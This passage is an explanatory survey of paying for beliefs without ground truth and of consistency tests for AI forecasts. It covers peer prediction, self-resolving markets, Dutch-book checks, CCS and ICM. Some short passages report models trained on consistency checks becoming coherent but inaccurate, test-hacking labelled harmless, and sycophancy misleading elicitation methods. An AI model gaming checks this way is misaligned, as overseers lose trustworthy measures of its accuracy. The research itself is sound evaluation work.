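The hospital in the last example could ask a panel of neurologists whether its patients feel pain. It could not pay them for accuracy, because nobody will ever learn the answer. A flat fee would give them no reason to think hard or to admit an unpopular opinion. Economists and computer scientists have designed payments based on other people's reports instead of the missing answer.

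The simplest rule pays two people if their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 online game in which pairs of strangers labelled pictures. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains how this rule can lead people to withhold what they know. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" if she doubts that her partner knows the species.

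### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a better rule, the peer-prediction method. It treats each person's report as evidence about what someone else will report, and pays according to how well that evidence predicts the other person's report.

In a restaurant version of their worked example, half of all restaurants are good. A good one pleases 85% of its diners and a bad one pleases 45%, and everyone knows these figures. Anna eats at a new restaurant and tells the organiser whether she liked it. The organiser then calculates the probability that another diner, Ben, liked it, which is 71% if Anna liked her meal and 54% if she didn't. Under the matching rule, Anna should say "liked" even after a meal she disliked, since Ben is still more likely than not to say the same.

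Under peer prediction, the organiser looks up the probability that Anna's report implied for Ben's actual report, and pays her the natural logarithm of that probability plus $2. (The $2 only keeps the payments positive.)

| Anna's report | Payment if Ben says "liked" | Payment if Ben says "disliked" | Anna's average if she liked it | Anna's average if she disliked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "liked" | $1.66 | $0.76 | $1.40 | $1.24 |
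| "disliked" | $1.38 | $1.23 | $1.33 | $1.31 |

If Ben is honest, an honest report pays the most in both of the last two columns. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only her own report.

Diners are also in equilibrium if they all say "liked" whatever they ate. Each then earns $1.66, while honest diners earn $1.37 on average. A single diner who said "disliked" instead would get $1.38. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports don't depend on what anyone experienced.

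The method also fails if Anna's experience doesn't help her predict the report that determines her pay. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic research, describes a failed attempt to reward honest grading this way. The scheme compared each grader's report with a figure constructed to be independent of what she had observed. Her best report was therefore the average she would have expected before observing anything, and an internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

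### Bayesian truth serum

In peer prediction, the organiser has to know the diners' shared prior, which is what they believed before their meals. The psychologist Dražen Prelec removed this requirement in 2004 with a method he called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person two questions:

1. What is your answer?
2. What percentage of people will give each answer?

The second answer earns more the closer it comes to the actual percentages. The first earns

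log (actual share of people who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. The score is positive if an answer turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Honest reports earn more because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. A diner who disliked her meal expects 46% of diners to have disliked theirs, while one who liked hers expects 29%. The first diner therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share her view.

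Suppose the crowd is large and the restaurant figures are the same as before. If the restaurant is bad, 55% of diners say "disliked", against an average prediction of 37.5%, so that answer scores +0.38. If the restaurant is good, only 15% say "disliked", against an average prediction of 31%, and the score is −0.73. After a bad meal, Anna thinks there is a 79% chance that the restaurant is bad, so she expects an average score of +0.15 for "disliked" and, by the same calculation, −0.19 for "liked".

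The method still assumes that everyone started from the same prior, though the organiser need not know it. Lehmann points out that respondents in published datasets often have very different priors. The original version also needs a large group, because it compares predictions with actual percentages.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove a more general limit. In a large class of mechanisms where the organiser doesn't know the prior, at least one equilibrium in which people agree to swap the labels and then report faithfully always pays as much on average as honesty, or more. For instance, diners who liked their meals might all say "disliked", and the others "liked". The payments alone give diners no reason not to do this, though real diners are unlikely to do it.

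### Self-resolving prediction markets

These methods collect separate reports, which someone still has to combine into one credence. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a market that both collects the reports and combines them.

Participants arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier reports, and states a single probability for the claim. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last report then takes the place of the answer. The last few participants, say the last k, receive a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else for moving the probability closer to the final report. If the previous report was p, Anna's is q and the final one is r, she receives

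r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose Anna raises the probability from 50% to 60%. She gains about 10 cents per dollar of stake if the final report is 80%, and loses about 10 cents per dollar if it is 30%. The organiser could instead let people trade shares that each pay r dollars at the close, where r is the final report, so a final report of 80% would make each share worth 80 cents.

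Without the flat fee, a participant might mislead the person whose report determines her payment. In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' examples, the market stands at 50%, and the first participant's evidence will move an honest report to either 49% or 99%. The second participant has almost no evidence and will roughly repeat the first's report. If the first sees the evidence for 49% but reports 99%, the second will report about 99% too, and two confident reports that agree score much better than two uncertain ones. But if many people with their own evidence report between the two, they reduce the effect of her lie.

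The random closing time also prevents a problem that Miller and colleagues noticed, which is that a chain of known length can unravel. The last person has no later report to match, so she may answer carelessly. The person before her then has nothing reliable to predict, and so on back to the start. In a self-resolving market, nobody knows whether she is near the end. If the market closes with probability 1/120 after each report and k is 20, it lasts for 120 reports on average, and each participant's payment has an 85% chance of depending on the final report.

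Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if k is large enough and five assumptions hold:

- Everyone is rational and cares only about her average payment, and everyone knows this.
- They share a prior, which covers both the claim and the evidence that people would see if it were true or false.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different credences, so others can work out from a report what its author saw.
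- Once the true answer is given, one person's evidence says nothing more about another's.
- Nobody's evidence is negligibly weak or overwhelmingly strong.

The proof relies on a limit on how far one person can shift the final report. The limit shrinks as more people report after her, but slowly when evidence is weak. If a finding turns up in 60% of cases when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, each further report lowers the limit by only 2%.

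Uninformative equilibria exist here too, since everyone could repeat the same number. But then nobody improves on the previous report, so everyone after the first participant earns nothing, except those on the flat fee. This makes the equilibrium much less tempting than the one in which all diners say "liked". Using a single final report to settle all payments matters because, in a variant that settles each payment against the report a fixed, even number of steps later, participants could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts.

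### What happens when everyone shares an error

If the assumptions hold and people play the honest equilibrium, the organiser learns what the participants would believe if they pooled all their evidence. Whether that belief is accurate depends on the prior they share.

Suppose the hospital's patients do feel pain. Twenty neurologists each examine a recording from a different patient, looking for a brain rhythm that appears in 60% of patients if they feel pain and in 40% if they don't. Twelve neurologists find it and eight don't. Each recording with the rhythm multiplies the odds of pain by 1.5, and each recording without it divides them by 1.5, so the 20 results multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

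If the neurologists all start with a credence of 50%, honest reports bring the market to 84%. If they all start at 1%, honest reports bring it to 4.9%, just below the 5% at which the hospital would buy the second drug. In both cases, the neurologists have read the recordings and updated their credences correctly.

More evidence would correct this error. If there were 100 neurologists and 60 found the rhythm, the second group would reach 97%. But the shared prior also includes the 60% and 40% figures. The neurologists cannot have measured those, because nobody has ever checked which patients feel pain, so they may have the two figures reversed.

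| Shared credence at the start | How they interpret the rhythm | Final report with 20 neurologists | Final report with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | correctly | 84% | 99.97% |
| 1% | correctly | 4.9% | 97% |
| 50% | the wrong way round | 16% | 0.03% |

In the last row, adding participants makes the result worse. Yet these participants earn exactly as much as those in the first row, because they report 40% wherever the first group reports 60%, and the formula pays the same for both. A lone neurologist who knew the right interpretation, and knew that her colleagues had it backwards, would earn the most by reporting the number she expected them to finish on.

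With an independent sentence, there may be no evidence to share. Imagine a group with the beliefs of the logical inductor that prices "PA is consistent" at 1 cent. Each member searches a different batch of PA proofs and finds no contradiction, as they all expected. So everyone honestly reports 1%, and the market closes at 1%. An observer couldn't tell this honest reporting from an uninformative equilibrium.

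### Experiments

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and concluded, in a May 2025 version of the review, that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend any of them yet. Most are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) report one of the larger tests in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Their method pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group. They acknowledge that forecasters could settle on a lazy answer. For example, three forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century might all say zero or repeat the same figure from a quick search. If everyone knows that one of the three always researches the question carefully, and expects careful research to lead to a single figure, only that figure remains an equilibrium.

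Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 participants ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of June 2021. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. In the first group, they offered $100 prizes to the five people closest to the actual outcomes. In the second, they offered them to the five closest to a panel of 17 proven forecasters. In the third, they drew the winners by lot. They measured errors in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower numbers are better.

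| What determined the prize | Participants | Median error, single best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The panel's forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| A lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly on single estimates, and both clearly beat the third. People who competed on actual outcomes did slightly better on the full range of estimates (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that a prize for predicting experts makes people try harder. But as Lehmann notes, participants were predicting proven forecasters, whom they had reason to think were more accurate than themselves. It is less clear what would happen if two equally skilled groups had to predict each other.

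In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, Gao and co-authors had online workers repeatedly play a simple version of peer prediction, and the workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A control group with fixed pay was more honest. However, the experiment favoured fixed pay, because the game made collusion easy and honesty took no effort.

Two experiments compared ordinary prediction markets with markets that settle at their own prices. The self-settling markets were simpler than the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, who said that theirs still needed empirical tests. In 2020, Ahlstrom-Vij asked participants to estimate the share of black balls in an urn from random draws, and the self-settling markets were as accurate as the ordinary ones. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realised that their market was unusual. A 2012 study by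 Slamka and co-authors had 78 participants, and three self-settling designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market. None of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions, which makes the small gap hard to interpret.

Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum measure how people respond to being told that honesty will maximise their score, rather than how they respond to the scoring formula, which researchers usually leave unexplained. The assurance works well. When Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, those who were given the assurance claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names. In one of their experiments, people received no assurance and only saw their scores, and their answers still became more accurate as they went along.

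More recent results are mixed. In a 2025 experiment, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained the payments and asked people to guess which of two boxes the experimenter had chosen. Participants could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from that box before guessing. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of these tasks than those with fixed pay, but fewer than those who bet on the actual box. In another 2025 study, a very similar mechanism made no difference to honesty.

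*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. Its method rewards a participant according to how much its answer improves experts' predictions of the other participants' answers, and the paper proves that answering honestly is an equilibrium. The neurologists' problem could arise here too, because models that learned the same falsehood from similar training data would help predict one another's answers.

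### Hidden answers and missing ones

In the experiments that measured accuracy, the experimenters eventually compared the reports with the correct answer. The participants' evidence also depended on that answer, as when they drew balls from the urn. Although such experiments can show that people become more careful or more honest when their pay depends on their peers' reports, they can't show that a group's consensus is accurate on a subject where nobody has ever been able to check what the evidence means.

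An organiser who can check even a few answers has a simpler option. Lehmann gives the example of asking experts whether ten published studies would replicate. If the organiser will repeat one study, chosen at random, and pay according to the result, experts should answer honestly about all ten. A small chance of checking is enough, since the organiser can compensate with a larger payment, but this doesn't work for a claim that nobody can ever check, because the chance is zero.

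Another method, choice-matching, ties the unanswerable question to one that will have an answer. For example, an organiser who wants to know how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 also asks whether a company will reach a milestone by 2030. People earn more if others who gave the same answer about 2100 predict the milestone well. This works only if respondents agree on how the two questions are related. Zawojska and Krawczyk tried it in Warsaw in 2022, pairing willingness to pay for solar panels with willingness to pay for reforestation. Only 54% of respondents expected the two to rise together, and 25% expected the opposite.

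Some questions that never resolve resemble ones that do. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters how various policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Nobody can observe deaths under a policy that the government didn't adopt, but the forecasters could draw on what people had learned about how the virus spreads, so it seems reasonable to give their estimates some weight. The similarity of the two teams' forecasts adds less support than it might appear to, because the prize was for predicting the other team's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) recommends the same method for very long-range forecasts, where the connection to tested knowledge is often weaker.

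It is weaker still for questions about consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts on whether and when computers might have experiences, and tested how well they predicted one another's answers. The better predictors expected the total capacity for such experiences to grow faster once it existed, but their views on most questions were similar to everyone else's. The report concludes that skill at predicting peers may be little evidence of whether someone's own views are accurate.

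Lehmann doubts that these mechanisms suit philosophy, because the mechanisms assume that everyone has imperfect evidence of the same truth. That assumption may fail for the continuum hypothesis. Srinivasan and colleagues' fourth assumption refers to the true answer, but if Hamkins is right about the multiverse, the hypothesis has no single true answer. Set theorists could still run a self-resolving market on it and get paid, but the final report would measure only their opinions.

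## Consistency tests for AI forecasts and judgments

Peer-based payments need several people with their own evidence. An evaluator who has only one AI system can instead ask it many related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. She can do this even if the system knows far more than she does or the outcome is decades away, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

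### Tests without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. Evaluators pick questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known relation, then look for answers that violate it. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Evaluators can check this without knowing the correct probability of either event.

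The three researchers tried the method on chess, forecasting and legal judgments, which lack an answer key for different reasons. A chess position has a definite value under perfect play, but for most positions nobody can compute it. A forecast will resolve, but only later. People may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance after that move was played. An evolutionary algorithm that searched for positions with the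 largest disagreement found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

For the legal test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

The forecasting test had 380 questions in 1,220 variants. The table shows how often the answers from two OpenAI models of the time contained what the researchers called a strong violation. The last column shows the results when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and answer both together.

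| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 53% | 11% | 3% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Quantities such as sports records move only one way over time | 42% | 16% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% | 69% |

The new instructions nearly solved the negation problem but didn't help with the other checks. Fluri and colleagues saw this as a small sign that fixing one kind of inconsistency need not produce consistency in general. The rows are hard to compare because each check had its own measure. A gap of more than 20 percentage points counted as a strong violation of the negation check, but a gap of more than 4 points was enough for Bayes' rule, where the measure took a square root.

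### How a violation becomes a profit

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) replaced these separate measures with the profit a trader could make from the inconsistency. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then turned these into groups of related questions. Some groups contained a question and its negation or paraphrase, while others combined two questions, as in "A and B" or "B, given A".

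Pairing questions at random produces odd ones, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. So a language model rated 2,000 possible pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. Another model call rejected groups of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecaster then answered each question in a separate session, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

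The researchers score the answers by treating them as the prices of a logarithmic market maker. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. Self-resolving markets use the same payment rule, but with the final report in place of the true answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to a claim and q to its negation. A trader moves these prices to c and 1 − c, which are coherent. Her total gain is

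- ln(c/p) + ln(c/(1 − q)) if the claim is true
- ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)) + ln((1 − c)/q) if the claim is false.

Her guaranteed profit is highest when c makes the two lines equal. It is then

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If p is 50% and q is 60%, the trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and makes 1 cent either way. Anna would lose 4 cents with her prices of 60 cents for rain and 60 cents for no rain. A forecaster fails a check if the trader can make at least 1 cent.

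The formula penalises errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but the trader makes more from the first pair, nearly 6 cents. This seems right, since going from 1% to 11% turns a remote possibility into a serious one.

A second score compares the inconsistency with the random error of a forecaster who simulates many futures and reports how often each event occurs.

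### Consistency and later accuracy

The questions concerned events between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

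The next table gives the correlation between the trader's profit and the Brier score across forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. A value near 1 means the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
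| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the second score, the correlations for all ten checks were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. This is encouraging, but there were few forecasters, many shared the same underlying model, and the researchers left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Consistency as scored by the arbitrage measure predicted accuracy only slightly better than these error rates did.

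Even the stronger models of that year failed often. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

### Results for current models

Recent models still contradict themselves, though how much depends on how people ask. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they showed the model the past 60 daily returns and asked separately about 14 events on the next trading day. They then calculated the largest guaranteed profit from bets on all 14 answers together, with total stakes of one share.

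In one case, a model gave the return a 40% chance of falling in the range just below zero, a 38.33% chance of falling in the range just above it, and an 81.67% chance of falling in either. At those prices, a trader can buy a third of a share in each of the narrow ranges and sell a third of a share in the combined one. The payouts cancel, and she keeps about 1.1 cents.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. If the profit is 20 cents, every coherent set of probabilities differs from the model's by at least 20 percentage points on some question.

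The models' Brier scores covered a much narrower range, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.91). Some of that agreement may be an artefact, because several models were trained on data from after the test dates, and a model that had memorised the returns would be both accurate and perfectly consistent.

GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. It also became less consistent when told that the requester had drunk coffee that morning, and a note that the requester's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects. But the inconsistency almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one session. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found excellent consistency in most of the models it tested, since its checks compare probabilities for the possible outcomes of a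 single event.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of reconciling inconsistent forecasts. Their forecaster was GPT-5.1 with access to news. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or at least 5%. In the table, negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 100%" |
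|---|---|---|
| A smaller model, trained for the task, revises the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| An untrained model revises the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The best method left some violations and relied on the forecaster's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

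### A forecaster that is coherent and wrong

A system can pass every consistency check and still be badly mistaken. Take the claims that in 2040 a fusion power station will be selling electricity (A) and that electricity will be cheaper than it is today (B). One forecaster, the Optimist, gives 72% to both claims being true, 8% to A alone, 8% to B alone and 12% to neither. Another, the Pessimist, gives 12% to both and 72% to neither, with the same 8% for each claim alone. Each forecaster calculates all its answers from its own four probabilities.

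| Question | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| not A | 20% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| A and B | 72% | 12% |
| A or B | 88% | 28% |
| B, given A | 90% | 60% |
| B, given not A | 40% | 10% |

Both forecasters pass all ten checks. For example, P(A) × P(B given A) is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the Optimist and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the Pessimist, which matches each forecaster's P(A and B).

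No logical check can rule out a forecaster whose prices obey the laws of probability, because those prices never give a trader a sure profit. This holds for any probability distribution, so consistency leaves the choice of distribution open, just as the builder of a logical inductor can choose the limiting price of an independent sentence. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

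Suppose a third forecaster had given 85% to A and 25% to "not A", and A turns out to be true. That forecaster fails the negation check, because a trader could have made 1.6 cents from its forecasts. Yet its average squared error on the two questions is only 0.04, compared with 0.64 for the Pessimist, which has a perfect consistency score.

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks and one on expected evidence. By their definitions, this forecaster passes seven of the ten consistency checks, failing only the two that multiply conditional probabilities and one that splits "A or B" into "A" and "B without A". On the news questions, these three checks also had the highest correlations between arbitrage profit and Brier score. The other seven may be poor guides to accuracy because a forecaster can pass them without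 knowing anything about the questions.

### Why accurate models tend to be consistent

Inconsistency does cause some error directly. An older theorem by Predd and colleagues, which *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* extends, implies that moving an inconsistent set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowers their total squared error whatever happens. For the third forecaster above, the nearest consistent answers are 80% and 20%. Moving to them lowers the total squared error from 0.085 to 0.080 if A is true, and from 1.285 to 1.280 if A is false.

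The guaranteed gain of 0.005 is tiny next to the difference between a good forecaster and a bad one, and it applies only to the total. When A is true, the answer to A gets worse, going from 85% to 80%. This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain in accuracy from a forecaster that arbitrages GPT-4o-mini's answers against each other and keeps only the corrected answer to the original question.

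Most of the correlation must therefore have another source, most likely that the same abilities improve both accuracy and consistency. A model that uses relevant base rates and ignores irrelevant details, such as the requester's coffee, will tend to be more accurate and to give matching answers to related questions. Training for one can then improve the other. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting made the small model Qwen3-8B more consistent on the checks of Paleka and colleagues. The trader's average profit fell by 15%, although the model got worse on the negation check.

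Inconsistency can also reveal gaps in what a model has learned. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* tested the model Qwen2.5-7B with yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Its answers about capital cities and people's ages were almost perfectly consistent. On the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, which the model seemed unsure of, the median guaranteed profit was 43 to 48 cents out of a possible 50. But the smaller Qwen2.5-3B had a median of zero on all these topics, though it probably didn't know more about rivers than the larger model. Both models gave nearly all their answers with extreme confidence, which can make answers match even when they are wrong.

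According to the same paper, training on human text can produce contradictions. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that imitates the text perfectly might then give the claim 80% when asked in one style and 20% when asked in the other. A trader could profit by buying at 20 and selling at 80. More data of the same kind would not help, since the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

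### Training on the test

Training models to pass consistency checks can raise their scores without improving the abilities that used to produce high scores. Paleka and colleagues warn of this and suggest an adversary that keeps inventing new checks. That would prevent a model from learning to pass only a few fixed checks, but the Pessimist would pass the new ones as well.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* compares two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One was trained only on facts with known answers. The other was also penalized by the profit the best trader could make on negations and rephrased questions, including questions without known answers. The median profit on negations was 0.3 cents for the second version, compared with 33 cents for the first. But two of the second version's four training runs produced models whose answers no longer tracked the truth and were no better than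 chance on simple chains of comparisons. The paper describes two ways a model can become consistent but inaccurate. It may drift towards 50% on everything, or give extreme answers that agree with each other but have little to do with the facts.

Another experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on questions with known answers. Eight of ten runs then met the paper's standard for stability, with low inconsistency and an average accuracy of 85% on new facts, compared with 83% for models trained without the trader. The same settings worked less well with a larger model, and one run in four collapsed.

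The repair method of Yuan and colleagues has a similar safeguard, since its training rewards accuracy on resolved questions as well as consistency. Developers can't reward accuracy on a claim that never resolves, so they can only train on other questions and hope that the accuracy carries over. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using Dutch-book profit as a training signal because it gives an exact score for a whole set of forecasts, but a developer who used it alone would have no way to favour the Optimist over the Pessimist.

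### Contrast-consistent search

Some researchers use consistency to look for information inside a model rather than to test what it writes. A model may repeat a common misconception even though its internal computations distinguish truth from falsehood. In 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method intended to find that distinction without using correct answers.

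Researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". They run the model on both and record its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. After removing the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, they train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, its penalty for the question is

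(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the negation check. The second discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions, despite the hope that few features of a text other than its truth would. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for all others. Both terms are then zero, so this probe does as well as one that detects truth.

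They also prove that, with a slightly corrected version of the second term, reversing any probe's verdicts on any chosen set of questions leaves the penalty unchanged. For example, 90% for "Yes" and 20% for "No" could become 10% and 80%. Reversing all the verdicts is like turning the Optimist into the Pessimist. In practice, researchers have used correct answers to decide which of a probe's two verdicts means "true".

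These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with the language model Chinchilla. When they gave it film reviews, probes trained by CCS could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many of the probes detected the added word perfectly.

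A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched. In another test, Alice deliberately misclassified texts about companies, and nearly half of the probes reproduced her wrong answers on new texts about companies.

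Consistency may not explain the successes of CCS. A standard statistical method gave similar answers by finding the direction in which activations vary most, without taking consistency into account.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the features of a model likely to behave like truth are few enough for researchers to list them and pick the right one, as a defender of CCS might suggest. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so stricter logical conditions might still pick out one of these sets instead of what the model itself treats as true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising the activations within clusters to remove distracting features. This may remove the effect of added words such as "banana" and "shed",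 but it seems less likely to remove a well-informed character's beliefs.

### Internal coherence maximization

A later method relies mainly on how well a model can predict its own answers from one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization (ICM). The goal is to label a set of statements true or false, without correct answers, and then train the model on the labels. The method looks for labels that score highly on

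α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To measure mutual predictability, the method computes the model's probability for each label given all the others and adds up the logarithms. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled statements, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

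Suppose the statements are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests", and the reverse of each. Logic requires only that each statement and its reverse get different labels. Calling lying and test-hacking more harmless is therefore as consistent as calling honesty and correct code more harmless. ICM selects the second labelling because the model has learned from human text how people use the word "harmless".

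The table gives the accuracy of models trained in three ways. The supplied labels were the correct answers in every row except helpfulness, where they came from one human annotator per example.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to maths problems | 78% | 77% | 67% |
| Spot common misconceptions | 92% | 91% | 63% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 66% | 68% | 53% |
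| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 81% | 80% | not tested |

These are impressive results for a method that uses no labels. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, although their labels were perfectly consistent. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

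Logical consistency is a secondary part of ICM. Without it, ICM's search often gave every pair of replies the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. On the misconceptions task, removing it made results only moderately worse. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared simpler methods on the same data to see which parts of ICM matter. Anthropic reports that one technique that uses much less compute often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's. It has the model label the examples, puts those labels into the next prompt, and repeats.

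*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests why such methods work. It defines coherence as the probability that the original model assigns to a whole set of answers, and proves that optimising it improves accuracy if the model's starting distribution approximates the one that generates the data well. As with Demski's random theories, the result depends on the starting distribution. If everyone who wrote about the neurologists' brain rhythm had reversed its meaning, the most predictable set of labels would probably reverse it too.

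ICM can also find the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added distracting features to a set of maths problems. Sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user, lowered the accuracy of most methods tested by more than 10 percentage points. Differences in punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points, and differences in grammatical tense by less than 2. The paper suggests that the methods follow whichever feature stands out most to the model, and that the same is true of methods that train on easy questions with known answers and are then applied to hard ones. The paper also tried the cluster approach on some of the data, but this didn't change the overall results.

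### What a passed test is worth

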